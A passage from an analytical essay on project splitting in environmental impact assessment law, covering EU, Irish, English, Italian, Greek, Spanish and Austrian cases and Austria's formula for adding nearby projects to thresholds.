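The Court had already dealt with a divided route in Spain. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 16 September 2004*, in case C-227/01, concerned a 13.2 km section of railway between Las Palmas and Oropesa, on the Mediterranean coast. Spain was adding a second track and preparing the line for speeds of up to 220 km/h. For 7.64 km the railway would follow a new route around the town of Benicasim. The section belonged to a 251 km line from Valencia to Tarragona, which was part of a corridor to the French border.

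Annex I required an assessment for "lines for long-distance railway traffic" but set no threshold in kilometres. Spain argued that the project only improved an existing line, and that a track between two towns 13.2 km apart was not long-distance. The Court held that a second track could have significant effects of its own, such as noise and harm to wildlife, and that the section was part of the 251 km line. Otherwise, a government could cut any long-distance railway into short sections and never have to assess the sections or the whole line.

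So the whole line determined what kind of project the section was. This closes a gap that the M-30 judgment might seem to leave. If a category has no minimum length, a developer can't avoid it by splitting a project into shorter pieces, but can still describe each piece as a more modest kind of project than it is.

Spain also said that its authorities had acted in good faith. The Court found this irrelevant, because a state that simply misreads the directive still breaches it. Finally, Spain pointed to a 1992 assessment of Benicasim's development plan, which had set aside land for the bypass. That assessment covered only one town's territory, and the Court held that it could not replace an assessment of the wider project.

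### Seven kilometres of a power line

The CJEU's *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009), case C-205/08, concerned a proposed 220 kV power line 48.4 km long, with about 41 km in Italy and 7.4 km in Austria. Annex I requires an assessment for overhead lines of that voltage longer than 15 km, and Austrian law had the same threshold.

The Italian company planning the line asked the government of Carinthia, the Austrian province on the border, whether the project needed an assessment. The province measured the Austrian part and said no. It argued that the directive had no rule for measuring projects that cross a border, so each state could apply its national law to its own section. Carinthia's environmental ombudsman appealed.

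The Court sided with the ombudsman. Relying on the Madrid and railway judgments, it held that Austria could not ignore the part of the line in Italy when deciding whether the project needed an assessment. Cross-border projects were not exempt just because the directive did not mention them.

In this case Italy would probably have assessed its 41 km anyway. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer delivered on 25 June 2009* (Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer, 2009), which advised the Court before it decided, gives a clearer example of the danger. If a 29 km line had 14.5 km in each country, and each country measured only its own part, neither would assess any of it. The line would escape assessment because it crossed a border, without the developer doing anything underhand.

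The ruling settles the matter for Annex I projects, where the directive itself sets the thresholds. The answer is less clear for Annex II projects, where each state can set its own. An 8 km road might cross from a country with a 5 km threshold into one with a 10 km threshold. Even if both countries measure the whole road, only the first will require an assessment.

The whole route determines whether an assessment is required, but not necessarily what each assessment covers. The Commission confined its railway case to the 13.2 km section, although it used the 251 km line to prove that the section needed an assessment. Austria had to assess the project in its own territory. Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer expected more from the two countries, since developers must describe the physical characteristics of the whole project and authorities must cooperate across the border. A state could still end up with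 a separate assessment for each section of a long road and no assessment that compares possible routes for the whole road.

### When a section is useful alone

A rule against splitting is easy to apply to routes. A map shows that the sections connect, they usually belong to the same category of project, and an authority can add up their lengths and compare the total with a threshold. The sections often depend on each other too. For example, an Austrian power line that stops at the Italian border carries no electricity to Italy.

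The railway case was less straightforward. A second track between Las Palmas and Oropesa lets trains pass each other there even if the rest of the line has only one track, so Spain had some basis for calling the project a local improvement. The Court gave this argument no weight, probably because accepting it would have exempted so much railway construction. Governments normally build large railways in stages, and almost every stage is useful by itself.

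That reasoning works for the category "long-distance railway" because it doesn't matter exactly where the line ends, but a threshold in kilometres needs two end points. A council might build a 4 km bypass around a village on a 200 km national road. The bypass is part of the longer road in the same way that the Oropesa section was part of the line to Tarragona, but nobody would call it a 200 km project.

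Madrid had a named scheme that marked the project's limits. But if sections count as one project only when a scheme covers them, a developer can avoid a combined assessment by not announcing one. The original M-30 ring took shape over almost 30 years without a single overall design, according to the city's study. Its stages were close together, similar and connected by traffic, so the three factors would favour treating them as one project. But no larger project existed at the time, and the Court did not decide whether the factors are enough without one.

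Other courts have asked more directly how much the projects depend on each other. Irish and English judges have looked at functional interdependence, and American judges at independent utility, meaning that a project would be worth building even if the related ones were never built. A better junction at the Avenida de América would ease traffic even if Madrid had never dug a tunnel, so an American court might well allow it to be assessed separately. Under the Madrid factors, a judge could still count it with the rest because of the traffic they share. The Court did not say how much shared traffic would be enough.

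## Two permits or one project: an Irish wind farm and an English bridge

Unlike the sections of a road or railway, which join up on a map, a wind farm and the cable that carries its power look nothing alike. Different companies may build them, and the developer can apply for permission years apart. The directive defines a project to include construction works, installations, schemes and "other interventions in the natural surroundings", but doesn't indicate where one project ends and the next begins. British courts still quote that definition after Brexit, as the Court of Session's *Raeshaw Farms Limited against Scottish Ministers and another* (2026) shows. The Madrid factors (proximity, similarity and interaction) describe how two pieces relate on the ground, but Irish and English judges have relied more on the simpler question of whether anyone would build one piece without the other.

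### Six turbines and no cable

Framore Ltd wanted to build six wind turbines near Ballingeary in County Cork, each 100 metres high, according to the Irish Examiner's *Judge quashes permission for Cork wind farm*. Ireland's national planning board, An Bord Pleanála, gave permission in November 2013. Framore had submitted a full environmental study of the turbines, but it left out their connection to the national grid. The network company, ESB Networks, had not finished its proposals for the connection, which could have run overhead or underground.

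Several neighbours challenged the permission in court. Peart (2014), in *Pol O Grianna and Others v Framore Ltd*, found no serious fault in how the board had dealt with noise, but accepted the complaint about project splitting. The judge held that the turbines and the grid connection were one project because each depended on the other. Framore could not study the connection while another company was still planning it, but the judge saw no real harm to Framore in waiting for those plans, and quashed the permission.

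In 2015 Peart sent the application back to the board, rejecting an argument that doing so could not cure the breach, according to later judgments that cite the High Court of Ireland's *Pol O Grianna and Others v an Bord Pleanála and Others*. Framore then submitted a revised study that included about 11.5 km of underground cable to a substation in County Kerry. In June 2016 the board approved the six turbines again, with one moved 50 metres. It attached a condition that the permission did not cover the cable, which would need a separate application unless it was exempt from planning permission.

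The neighbours returned to court and asked, reasonably, how the board could properly assess a cable that it had no power to refuse or regulate. Framore called this legal formalism, and McGovern (2017), in *Ó Gríanna & ors -v- An Bord Pleanála & ors*, largely agreed. The law allowed consent to come in stages, and the board had assessed the combined effects before it permitted the turbines, as it was required to do.

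So one project can still need two permits, provided that the authority assesses the whole project before granting the first. But the neighbours had a point, because the turbine permission gave the board no obvious way to enforce any careful cable-laying methods the revised study might describe. If the cable turned out to be exempt, there might never be a second permission through which to enforce them.

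The same case also dealt with where one project ends and another begins. Framore's revised plans allowed a nearby wind farm, Cleanrath, to send its power through the same substation. The neighbours' consultant said this made Cleanrath's connection part of the project. McGovern accepted the board's view that the two wind farms were separate, since either could connect to the grid even if the other was never built. The board had to consider their cumulative effects, but did not have to treat them as one project.

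### The bridge to nowhere

Tewkesbury Borough Council, in the west of England, was leading plans for a "garden town" of up to 10,195 homes. The first phase would put about 3,180 of them on land straddling the Bristol to Birmingham railway, mostly on its eastern side, and could not go ahead without a new road bridge. The council would normally have settled its housing policy first and then sought permission for the whole phase. But the government was offering housing infrastructure funding for a limited period, and the council won just over £8.1 million to build the bridge early. In return, it promised to use its best endeavours to deliver 826 homes.

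The council then applied to its own planning committee for permission to build only the bridge, which local people called the "bridge to nowhere". After construction, the builders would remove the temporary access roads and fence off the bridge in the middle of a field.

In 2020 the council screened the bridge separately from the new housing, found no likely significant effects, and decided that the bridge did not need an assessment. The committee approved the bridge the next year by ten votes to seven. Officials had told the councillors that enabling the housing was a significant benefit of the bridge, but that councillors could not consider the harm the housing might do.

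The parish council of Ashchurch lost in the High Court and appealed. Tewkesbury's barrister argued that there was no wider project to split, because the housing appeared only in a draft masterplan with no formal status, and nobody had applied for planning permission. Andrews (2023) rejected this argument in *R (Ashchurch RPC) v Tewkesbury BC*. If a wider project existed only once someone had applied for it, a developer could conceal a large plan and reveal it one piece at a time.

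Andrews accepted that Tewkesbury had hurried the bridge forward to get the money, and that there was no evidence it wanted to avoid an assessment. But its motives were irrelevant, as Madrid's had been. The council should have asked whether the bridge was an integral part of a larger project, and it never did. Andrews also found it irrational for the council to count the benefits of the housing but ignore its harms.

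The Court of Appeal quashed the permission and sent the application back to the council. Andrews thought there was strong evidence that the bridge and the housing were one project, but the court left that decision to the council. The Irish judge had decided the question himself.

### Four factors

Andrews recommended a list of factors as a useful reminder for planning authorities. Lang set out the list in *R(Wingfield) v Canterbury CC + Anr* (2019), a case about two adjacent housing sites near Canterbury, one for up to 370 homes and the other for up to 250. Lang drew the factors from earlier cases and did not present them as complete. The Irish judge decided the wind farm case five years before that, but the list is easy to apply to both disputes.

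| Factor | Turbines and grid connection | Bridge and housing |
|---|---|---|
| Common ownership: the same person owns or promotes both parts | Partly: Framore promoted the turbines, but depended on ESB Networks for the connection plans | Mostly: the council promoted both, but did not control the delivery of the homes |
| Simultaneous determination: one committee decides both on the same day, using reports that refer to each other | No | No |
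| Functional interdependence: one part could not function without the other | Yes | Yes |
| Stand-alone project: the part is justified on its own merits and would go ahead independently | No | No |

Neither case involved simultaneous determination, where applications are decided at the same time, yet both developers lost. This factor comes from Burridge, an English case about a biomass plant and a heat and power plant more than a kilometre apart, connected by a gas pipe. A committee considered both on the same day, and the Court of Appeal held that they were one project. Matching dates are good evidence of a single project, but different dates prove very little, because anyone who splits a project over time will apply for the pieces at different times.

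Separate ownership is also weak evidence that two projects are distinct, because a developer can hold each one through a different subsidiary. Lang's wording would catch some of these arrangements, since it covers sites promoted by the same person as well as sites with the same legal owner.

The two remaining factors concern dependence and are clear in both cases, since turbines are useless without a grid connection and a bridge is useless without a road. Lang thought that whether each part could stand alone was perhaps the most important factor, and it decided the Canterbury case too. Earlier owners of the two sites there had published a joint brochure in 2013 but soon stopped cooperating. By the time of the dispute, the sites had different owners, separate access and separate drainage, and each developer would have gone ahead without the other.

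Both sites were near the same protected wetland, and the resident who brought the Canterbury case argued that their overlapping environmental effects made them one project. This is close to the Madrid factor of interaction. Lang held that overlapping effects were relevant but not decisive, because they can also occur between unrelated projects that are near each other. This helps distinguish a divided project from separate schemes that happen to be close together, which the Madrid ruling had not explained how to do.

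### A road that Grantham wanted anyway

In Grantham, in eastern England, a road also came before the housing it would serve, and the Court of Appeal allowed the authority to treat them as separate projects. The road, a link in a southern bypass, was meant to take through traffic out of the town centre and would also open up land for as many as 4,000 homes. Larkfleet argued in 2015 that the road and the homes were one project. Estates Gazette's *Developer fails in appeal attack on Grantham link road* describes Larkfleet as a rival of the company behind the housing.

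The road and the housing were connected at least as visibly as the projects in Tewkesbury. The housing could not get permission without the road, and its developer was expected to pay part of the road's cost. The design included a roundabout with a stub of road ready to be extended into the new estate.

The court nevertheless found a strong need for the bypass whether or not anyone built the homes, according to Estates Gazette's law report, *R (on the application of Larkfleet Ltd) v South Kesteven District Council*. It saw the roundabout and stub as just sensible planning, because adding them later would have cost more. Estates Gazette reported that Lang had also noted in the High Court that the plans for the road came before those for the housing, and that the county council was promoting the road while a private developer was promoting the housing.

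Unlike the Tewkesbury bridge, the Grantham bypass had a purpose of its own. Lang's factor of functional interdependence, read literally, is present in Grantham too, since the homes could not function without the road. But the first part to come up for permission was the road, and it was the purpose of that first part that mattered.

The Grantham road also had a full environmental study, which covered the cumulative effects of the housing as far as anyone could predict them, whereas the Tewkesbury bridge had no assessment at all. English judges are much stricter when splitting lets a developer escape assessment altogether than when the only dispute is about how much the assessment should cover. The Irish wind farm fits neither situation neatly, because its turbines had a full study but nobody had examined the cable, even as a separate project with cumulative effects.

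The rulings on funding are harder to reconcile. In Grantham the court thought the housing developer's contributions were irrelevant to whether the road was a separate project. In Tewkesbury the funding agreement was some of the best evidence against the council, because it tied the bridge to 826 homes. The likely explanation is that the source of the money doesn't make two schemes one project, but the conditions attached to it can be evidence of what a scheme is for.

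A test based on purpose gives developers a reason to start with whichever piece is useful by itself. According to Tewkesbury's masterplan, the new link road would relieve traffic on the nearby A46. If the council had applied for the bridge and the link road together, it could have argued that drivers needed them regardless of the housing, and its case would have looked much more like Grantham's. American courts have had great trouble with the same problem, which they discuss as "independent utility".

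English judges also give authorities some latitude in deciding what counts as a single project. Lang treated this as the planning authority's decision, which a court can overturn only for irrationality or another legal error. In the Grantham case the Court of Appeal called it an "evaluative judgment", according to Landmark Chambers' *R (Larkfleet) v South Kesteven District Council*, but declined to say whether judges could decide the question themselves. Two councils facing similar facts could therefore reach different answers, and both decisions might survive a legal challenge.

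### When the later phases are still vague

Tewkesbury's best argument was practical. It had not chosen sites for the 826 homes or fixed the route of the link road, and its screening report concluded that a "robust" assessment of the wider development was impossible. In Grantham, too, the housing plans were not far enough advanced to fit the timetable for the road, as Mills & Reeve's *Larkfleet challenge to Grantham link road fails in the Court of Appeal* notes. An assessment of a town planned only in outline could easily be wrong, and Tewkesbury could have lost its grant by delaying the bridge.

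Andrews answered that the council had confused what the project is with what effects it will have. Vague plans make the effects harder to assess, but they don't change what the project is. A bridge that is useless without housing is part of a housing project even if nobody knows where the houses will go.

The second question was also easier to answer than the council had suggested. The council's transport consultants had modelled the traffic from 826 homes and a link road, although only "for information". Its heritage consultants had found that the bridge would do minor harm to the setting of two listed buildings 90 metres away. They did not consider the link road, although a rough assessment would have shown that it would have to pass closer to those buildings whatever its exact route.

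Andrews relied on an earlier case from Rochdale, in which the judge accepted that some projects evolve over years and that an authority can describe them accordingly. The authority needs as much information as it can reasonably get at the time, and can carry out further assessments as details emerge. But if it unlawfully decides to skip an earlier assessment, a later one does not make that decision lawful, so Tewkesbury could not rely on its promise to assess the housing when the applications arrived.

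Peart's simpler answer in the Irish case was to wait until the plans are ready. That is reasonable for a cable but would be a poor rule for a garden town, whose last phases may be decades away. Making a rough assessment now and a more precise one later suits a long development much better. It also addresses the court's worry in the Grantham case that nothing could start until everything was certain.

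Developers can also study more than one version of a later phase. After the Cork ruling, the Irish board asked the developer of a wind farm at Knocknamona, County Waterford, for details of its grid connection. According to Haughton (2017), in *Alen-Buckley & anor -v- An Bord Pleanála & anor*, the developer proposed two alternative routes, and objectors argued in court that this left the plans too uncertain. The law firm Pinsent Masons concluded from Tewkesbury that English developers should deal with the impacts of the wider development, however vague it is.

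The courts' test works less well when the later phases are secret rather than vague. Tewkesbury had published a masterplan and signed a funding agreement, so the parish council could show what the bridge was for. Even so, the firmest figure was the 826 homes in the agreement, about a quarter of those planned for the first phase. A private developer might put nothing in writing and give its first piece some use of its own. Andrews saw the danger of concealed plans, but authorities have no new way to discover them under the test.

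### The Irish rule in 2025

The Irish courts have kept the rule from the Cork case. Quinn (2025), in *North Westmeath Turbine Action Group & Anor v an Bord Pleanála & Ors*, called it well established that a valid assessment must cover a wind farm and its grid connection as one project. The dispute was about 13 turbines near the village of Coole and a 26 km grid connection through 21 townlands (small rural districts). The developer had learned from the earlier case and included the connection in its environmental report, and the board had assessed it. But the public notices described only the wind farm and some associated works, so people along the cable route were not told that the assessment concerned them.

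In June 2025 Quinn held that this breached the directive, because if the turbines and the cable are one project for the assessment, they are also one project for the public notice. He rejected the other grounds of challenge but said he would quash the permission. In November, after further argument about the remedy, he instead let the permission stand and made only a formal declaration that it had breached the directive.

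He reasoned that the developer could not start any of the wind farm works until it had permission for the grid connection. Getting that permission would require a new procedure with proper notice, which he thought would make the earlier mistake harmless. This restriction does prevent the worst outcome, in which a developer builds the turbines and then presents the cable as unavoidable. But people along the route will now comment on a cable for a wind farm that already has permission, and the board may find it harder to refuse the second permit after granting the first.

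## Four exploration permits in the Adriatic

Four adjoining exploration areas in the Adriatic looked like one project but were legally separate, unlike the wind farm and cable in Cork. On 27 August 2013 an Australian company, Global Petroleum, applied for four permits to explore for oil and gas in these areas, off Puglia in south-eastern Italy. Each area was slightly smaller than 750 km², the most that Italian law allows for one permit, and together they covered about 3,000 km². The region of Puglia said that the company was circumventing the law. In *Regione Puglia* (2022), case C-110/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that one operator could hold all four permits, subject to conditions, but that the authorities had to assess the combined effects of the four projects.

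### A cap, not a way out of assessment

Global Petroleum planned to search with air guns, which release compressed air under water to send seismic waves into the seabed. Because this can harm marine life, the surveys needed an environmental assessment before Italy could grant the permits. The company applied for four assessments in May 2014. The environment and culture ministries approved the first survey in October 2016 and the last in September 2017.

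So the company had not divided its plans to escape assessment. According to *Opinion of Advocate General Hogan* (Hogan, 2021), which advised the Court before it decided, the company could not lawfully have combined them either. The environment ministry had noted that a single application for 3,000 km² would have exceeded the 750 km² limit. Its technical committee therefore asked the company for more information to assess the cumulative effect of the four surveys.

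The earlier cases involved thresholds, above which a developer has to pay for a study and wait for it. The 750 km² limit is a cap, above which the developer gets no permit. If the judges had treated the four surveys as one project, the assessment rules would have required one study instead of four, but the cap would have ruled the project out. This is why the region wanted the surveys added together even though each was already under assessment.

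Puglia argued that the cap applied to the operator, so a company could hold several permits, but only if their total area stayed within 750 km². Otherwise, it said, a company could divide a single exploration project among several permits, harming both competition and the sea. A regional court in Lazio rejected all four of Puglia's claims. Puglia appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, which was more sympathetic and asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed the Italian system.

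### What the cap is for

The relevant EU law was a 1994 directive on licences for oil and gas exploration. A permit gives its holder an exclusive right to explore an area, so the directive limits the area to the size that is technically and economically justified for the "best possible exercise" of the activity. This limit aims to stop one company from reserving an area that several could explore more efficiently.

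Italian law also serves the same aim by allowing for larger areas. If an area is too small or too awkwardly shaped for good exploration, the minister may withhold the permit until the area can be combined with its neighbours. This power suggests that the cap on area size was not designed to protect marine life.

The Council of State feared that a few companies, or even one, would collect all the permits. The Court of Justice answered that the directive sets no limit on how many permits a company may hold. The directive also lets a state skip the usual open procedure when geology justifies giving an area to the company that already holds the adjoining one. That exception would make no sense if no company could hold two adjoining areas.

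Hogan added the Commission's practical point that if companies with permits could not bid for more, each round of licensing would have fewer bidders than the last. He was less persuaded by the argument from Italy and Global Petroleum that nobody would explore at sea for only 750 km². The company said that exploration could cost tens of millions of euros up front, and that Italian law also required financial guarantees of €200 million to €500 million. Hogan thought this showed at most that Italy had set the cap too low, which the directive allows.

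The Court did require that, if a state lets one operator collect permits without limit, the areas taken together must also allow the best possible exploration, and the exclusive rights must not undermine fair access and competition. It therefore agreed with the region that somebody has to assess the total area, but against a general standard rather than the figure of 750 km². It left the Italian judges to decide whether 3,000 km² met that standard. In *‘Salami Slicing’ of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive*, the lawyer Stangl (2022) found the outcome unsurprising because the directive gives states so much freedom, but noted that Europe's climate targets could justify stricter rules for fossil fuel projects.

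### Why the combined effects still counted

The Council of State had asked only about the licensing directive, and Hogan advised the Court to leave environmental law out of its answer. He found it unclear how the number of permits one operator held could affect an environmental assessment. His point holds to an extent, because an air gun does the same harm whoever fires it, but for the same reason authorities should assess combined effects whoever the operators are. Hogan accepted that they must do this and saw no sign that Italy had failed to.

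The Court nevertheless made the duty part of its ruling. It cited its judgments on Salzburg airport and the Bulgarian wind farms, which belong to the line of cases that began with Irish peat extraction. It held that authorities may need to consider cumulative effects to stop developers from getting round the law by splitting projects. Here, they had to assess the cumulative effect of the projects that the operator had presented "in its applications".

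Those words help fill a gap in the directive's screening criteria, which mention only "existing and/or approved" projects. The Court did not discuss that wording, but its answer clearly covers pending applications from the same operator. It is less clear whether the answer covers an application from a rival company to survey the next area, although the two surveys could disturb the same animals.

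The Court never decided whether the four surveys were one project. They probably were under the Madrid factors, since they adjoined each other, used the same technique and affected the same sea. The omission matters less here than it would for a road built in stages, because Global Petroleum had applied for all four permits at once and Italy had not yet granted any, so the authorities could consider the whole 3,000 km² while they were still free to refuse any part of it. Italy had suspended all new exploration permits until it adopted a national plan for suitable areas.

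### Limits on the company as well as the permit

Italy already had the kind of rule Puglia wanted, but with a much higher limit. Hogan's footnotes show how the country combined a cap on each permit with a cap on each operator.

| Rules | Most per permit | Most per operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 law | 500 km² | 3,000 km² nationally and 1,500 km² in one region, with no adjoining permits |
| 1967 law, transitional | 700 km² | 5,000 km² |
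| 1967 law, and 1991 law as first adopted | 1,000 km² | 10,000 km² |
| 1991 law as amended in 1996 | 750 km² | No limit in the law itself |
| Ministry decrees of 2011 and 2015 | 750 km² | 10,000 km² |

The 1957 law's ban on adjoining permits would have stopped Global Petroleum's plan. Under the later decrees, the company could have held thirteen full-sized permits side by side. The Council of State thought the 10,000 km² limit did not help competition, because it was more than thirteen times the area that Italy considered best for one permit.

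An official applying a cap on the operator only has to add up the area of its permits, without deciding whether two areas form one project, how close together they are, or whether the company would explore one without the other. Splitting an area into smaller ones doesn't help the operator, because the total stays the same. The 2015 decree also counted permits held by parent companies, subsidiaries and other members of the same corporate group, so a company could not get more area by applying through a subsidiary. The official does need to know who owns whom, and two independent companies working to a common plan would each get their own 10,000 km².

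This simplicity suits a rule about the concentration of rights, but it would work badly as a trigger for environmental assessment, because a rule about harm has to consider where the projects are. Such a trigger would count two surveys at opposite ends of Italy together because the same group ran them, and leave out a competitor's survey right beside one of them.

### Presuming that a project has been split

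After the ruling, the legal scholars Pouikli and Tsakalogianni (2022), in *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic*, compared the European case law with Greek judgments and administrative practice. They used the comparison to derive criteria that would serve as rebuttable presumptions. If a project met the criteria, the authority would presume that the developer had split it unless the developer showed otherwise. The scholars think standard criteria would help keep the whole permitting process lawful and put the precautionary principle into effect.

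The proposal would mainly change who has to produce the evidence. In Tewkesbury, a parish council had to find the funding agreement that linked the bridge to the housing. Under a presumption, the developer, who has the documents, would have to explain why a bridge in a field was not part of a housing scheme. An innocent developer could often answer quickly. If adjoining sites and a shared applicant were enough to raise the presumption, Global Petroleum could have rebutted it by pointing to the law that forbade a single application, although the authority would still have had to assess the combined effects.

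Greece offers an example of splitting in which no assessment was missing. A presentation on the website of the judges' forum EUFJE (2021) describes a plan to divert a river, with hydropower dams at Mesochora and Sykia and a 17.4 km tunnel. Greece had permitted the plan as a whole, but its Council of State ruled that it could not go ahead. By then the Mesochora dam was almost ready. In 2017 the authorities gave Mesochora its own permit after a separate assessment. The presentation calls this salami slicing, which seems fair if the dam still depended on the larger plan. If the dam can produce power without the diversion, the government could reply that it had dropped the unlawful part.

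Spanish judges have developed some practical signs for deciding whether wind turbines form one project or several. *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment* (Enríquez de Salamanca, 2016) reviews the case law, and *Examining 'Salami-Slicing' in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ghirxi, 2023), a University of Malta dissertation, reproduces its list of judgments. One regional court treated several groups of turbines as a single wind farm because they shared a transformer station. Another accepted a division into five because each part had its own access and power line. These signs are easy to check on a plan, but a developer can easily design around them, for example by paying for a second access road if it costs less than an assessment.

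### How common is splitting?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often projects are split. The European Commission's *On the application and effectiveness of the EIA Directive* (2009) reported continuing problems with salami slicing, "especially for big investment plans", but did not count cases. A Commission survey of the same year, which Ghirxi summarises, found that most member states had recorded cases, including pig farms in Romania, ski runs in Bulgaria, a petroleum terminal in Estonia and roads in several countries. Enríquez de Salamanca concluded that splitting is much more common than people generally accept. That may well be right, but it is a judgment based on literature, court cases and practice, mainly in Spain, not a measured rate.

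Official statistics are little help in measuring project splitting. Since 2017 member states have had to report how many projects they assess and screen, in which categories, how long assessments take and what they cost, where they have the data. They don't have to report splitting or the sizes of projects that fall below a threshold. Greece reported an average of 1,317 assessments a year, against 272 in Germany, according to the 2024 study for the European Commission. A high count could mean that few projects escape assessment, or that developers split large projects and each piece gets its own small assessment. National screening rules also differ enough to explain much of the gap.

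Most of the evidence therefore comes from litigation, which shows that developers split projects and how they do it, but not how often. A case reaches a judge only if somebody notices the pieces, suspects a connection and pays for a lawyer, so the most successful splits are never litigated. Many claims of splitting also fail, and the courts found nothing improper in roughly half of the 19 Spanish judgments on Enríquez de Salamanca's list. Twelve of the 19 concerned wind farms, but that may reflect how many wind farms Spain was building, and how many neighbours objected, more than how wind developers behave.

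A better method would be to check whether the sizes of all projects cluster just below a threshold. Textbooks list such clustering as a drawback of thresholds, but the best measurements come from other kinds of regulation. Under the American Clean Air Act, a plant usually faces stricter rules if it could emit 100 tons or more of a pollutant a year. In *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) studied permits for 46,348 facilities and found a marked cluster just below the limits. In their model, a plant that would otherwise have the potential to emit between 100 and about 124 tons does better to stay under 100.

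That is good evidence that companies respond to size limits, but the plants in the study mostly reduced their emissions rather than splitting. A plant can get under the limit by installing filters or agreeing to shorter hours, which makes the air cleaner. A study of assessment thresholds would face the same ambiguity. According to Ghirxi, researchers who examined 98 Danish screenings found that developers had adjusted about 45% of the projects before or during the process, for instance by making them smaller or moving them. A farmer who builds for fewer pigs reduces the harm, while one who builds the same number of sties under two names does not, but both would appear in the data as projects just below the threshold.

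England has an example, although its threshold determines who grants permission, not whether a project needs an assessment. Until the end of 2025, solar farms above 50 MW needed consent from the national government. In the Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Newark and Sherwood District Council* (2022), the council described two applications for 49.9 MW solar farms on adjoining land with the same owner. The applicants were different companies with the same address and agent. Solar Power Portal's *Infrastructure Planning Order puts legislation in place for higher solar NSIP threshold* (2025) describes a "planning dead zone" between 50 and 150 MW, where developers did not think national consent was worth the cost.

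The threshold rose to 100 MW on 31 December 2025 (Mills & Reeve, *Solar NSIP threshold raised to 100MW*, 2026). If developers were choosing project sizes to stay below the threshold, applications should now start to cluster just under 100 MW. To tell how many of those are halves of a larger project, a researcher would also need to know who owns the companies and the neighbouring land.

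## Austria's formula for adding projects together

In the Irish peat case, the Court of Justice told states to prevent project splitting but gave them no method for adding projects up. Under Austria's Environmental Impact Assessment Act 2000, officials add a proposed project to similar ones nearby and compare the total with the threshold, unless the new project is smaller than a quarter of the threshold. They can do most of this with a map and a list of permits, without asking what the developer intended or whether one part is useful without the other. This makes it the easiest of the environmental rules to imagine applying to AI training compute.

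Austrian legislators wrote the rule expressly in response to the Irish judgment, according to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2005/9/27 2004/06/0030* (2005), a summary of a ruling by the country's highest administrative court. They wanted to stop developers from dividing a project among several operators, and to count the combined effect of similar projects regardless of when they were approved or built. Ireland's forestry rule had added up only one applicant's planting over three years, whereas Austria's rule for new projects counts similar projects by any developer, however old.

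### How the sum works

The rule for new projects is in section 3(2) of the Act, and JUSLINE's *§ 3 UVP-G 2000 Gegenstand der Umweltverträglichkeitsprüfung* gives the text in force since July 2025. When a project is below its threshold, the authority has four questions to answer:

1. Which other projects count? They must be similar to the new one and have a spatial connection with it. They must also already exist, have approval or have an earlier complete application.
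2. Do these projects and the new one reach the threshold together?
3. Is the new project at least 25% of the threshold? This is the minimum share.
4. Are the combined effects likely to cause significant environmental harm?

The new project needs a full assessment only if the answers to the last three questions are all yes. The fourth step is a form of screening that Austrians call an individual examination. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2017/6/27 Ra 2017/10/0055* (2017) confirms that reaching the threshold jointly leads to this examination and not automatically to a full assessment. The authority makes only a rough check and has six weeks to decide. Nobody may issue a permit before the examination is finished, and the competent authority has up to three years to annul a permit issued too early.

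The Act also places the burden on the newcomer when several unrelated developers together cross the threshold, a question the Court of Justice had left open. Existing projects keep their permits, and only the planned project may need an assessment. This is hard on the last of four quarries on a river, but that is the only quarry whose plans the authority can still change.

In a case on the database JUSLINE, two retail projects had 680 and 699 public parking spaces, each below a threshold of 750. Each also had 104 spaces on the fourth floor of its car park that did not count, because the threshold covered only parking open to the public. The buildings formed an arc around the parking and shared an access road, so the judges added the public spaces together, for a total of 1,379. The same firm had drawn both sets of plans, and both applications were dated 7 March 2005.

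The current text counts a pending project only if its application came earlier, so two applications that arrive on the same day may not count toward each other. The authority would then have to rely on the Act's definition of a project, which can include several installations with a spatial and material connection. Deciding whether installations form a single project requires the kind of judgment that the arithmetic was supposed to avoid.

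### The minimum share becomes a new threshold

Suppose the threshold is 100 units, and a developer wants to build 40 units next to an existing project of 70.

| Application | Total with neighbours | Size as share of threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units at once | 110 | 40% | Individual examination |
| First part, 20 units | 90 | 20% | None |
| Second part, 20 units | 110 | 20% | None |

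The total is 110 units either way, but neither part reaches the minimum share, so a developer who divides the project avoids the examination. The rule is meant to stop developers from staying just below the 100-unit threshold, but it also gives them a reason to keep each part under 25 units.

A minimum share makes sense because without one, a shop with five parking spaces next to a large shopping centre would need an individual examination, and so would every small shop after it. The formula also makes splitting harder work. With no neighbouring projects and no aggregation rule, a developer could avoid assessment of 200 units by splitting them into three applications of 99, 99 and 2. Under the Austrian formula, the developer would need six applications, one of 99 and then five of 24 or fewer. If neighbouring projects had already reached the threshold, the developer would need nine.

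Nine applications on one site should look suspicious, but only to an official who sees all nine. Austria's formula doesn't help, because it requires the official to disregard each one.

### The five-year look-back

Section 3a sets separate rules for extensions (JUSLINE, *§ 3a UVP-G 2000 Änderungen*). An extension that adds at least 100% of the threshold normally needs an assessment automatically. A smaller one needs an individual examination if the enlarged site reaches the threshold and the extension adds at least 50% of the threshold. For the 50% test, the authority counts the extension's capacity together with any capacity it approved over the previous five years. The latest extension must again be at least 25% of the threshold by itself.

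Take a site that has had 100 units for many years, again with a threshold of 100.

| Extensions | Result for the last one |
|---|---|
| 30 units, then 30 three years later | Examination, because the sum is 60 |
| 30 units, then 30 six years later | None, because the first 30 no longer counts |
| 24 units, then 26 a year later | Examination, because the sum is 50 |
| 26 units, then 24 a year later | None, because 24 is below the minimum share |
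| 24 units every year for ten years | None |

The third and fourth rows contain the same 50 units in a different order. The formula counts earlier extensions, even small ones, only when the new extension is large, so a developer who knows this builds the larger piece first.

The five-year limit lets a developer add 49 units every six years without any trickery. It has a practical justification, since a business that grows with demand shouldn't have a car park it built decades ago counted against it forever. But the environmental effects can last longer than five years. The Act also treats growth on a developer's own site more leniently than a new project beside someone else's, because neighbouring projects more than five years old still count.

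The legislature has closed one gap. In the early 2000s the look-back covered only earlier extensions, so a developer could start with 99 units and add 49 two years later without an examination. The current wording covers all capacity approved in the period, which seems to include the original project. The total would then be 148 units, far above the 50 that leads to an examination.

### Twelve filings for one car park

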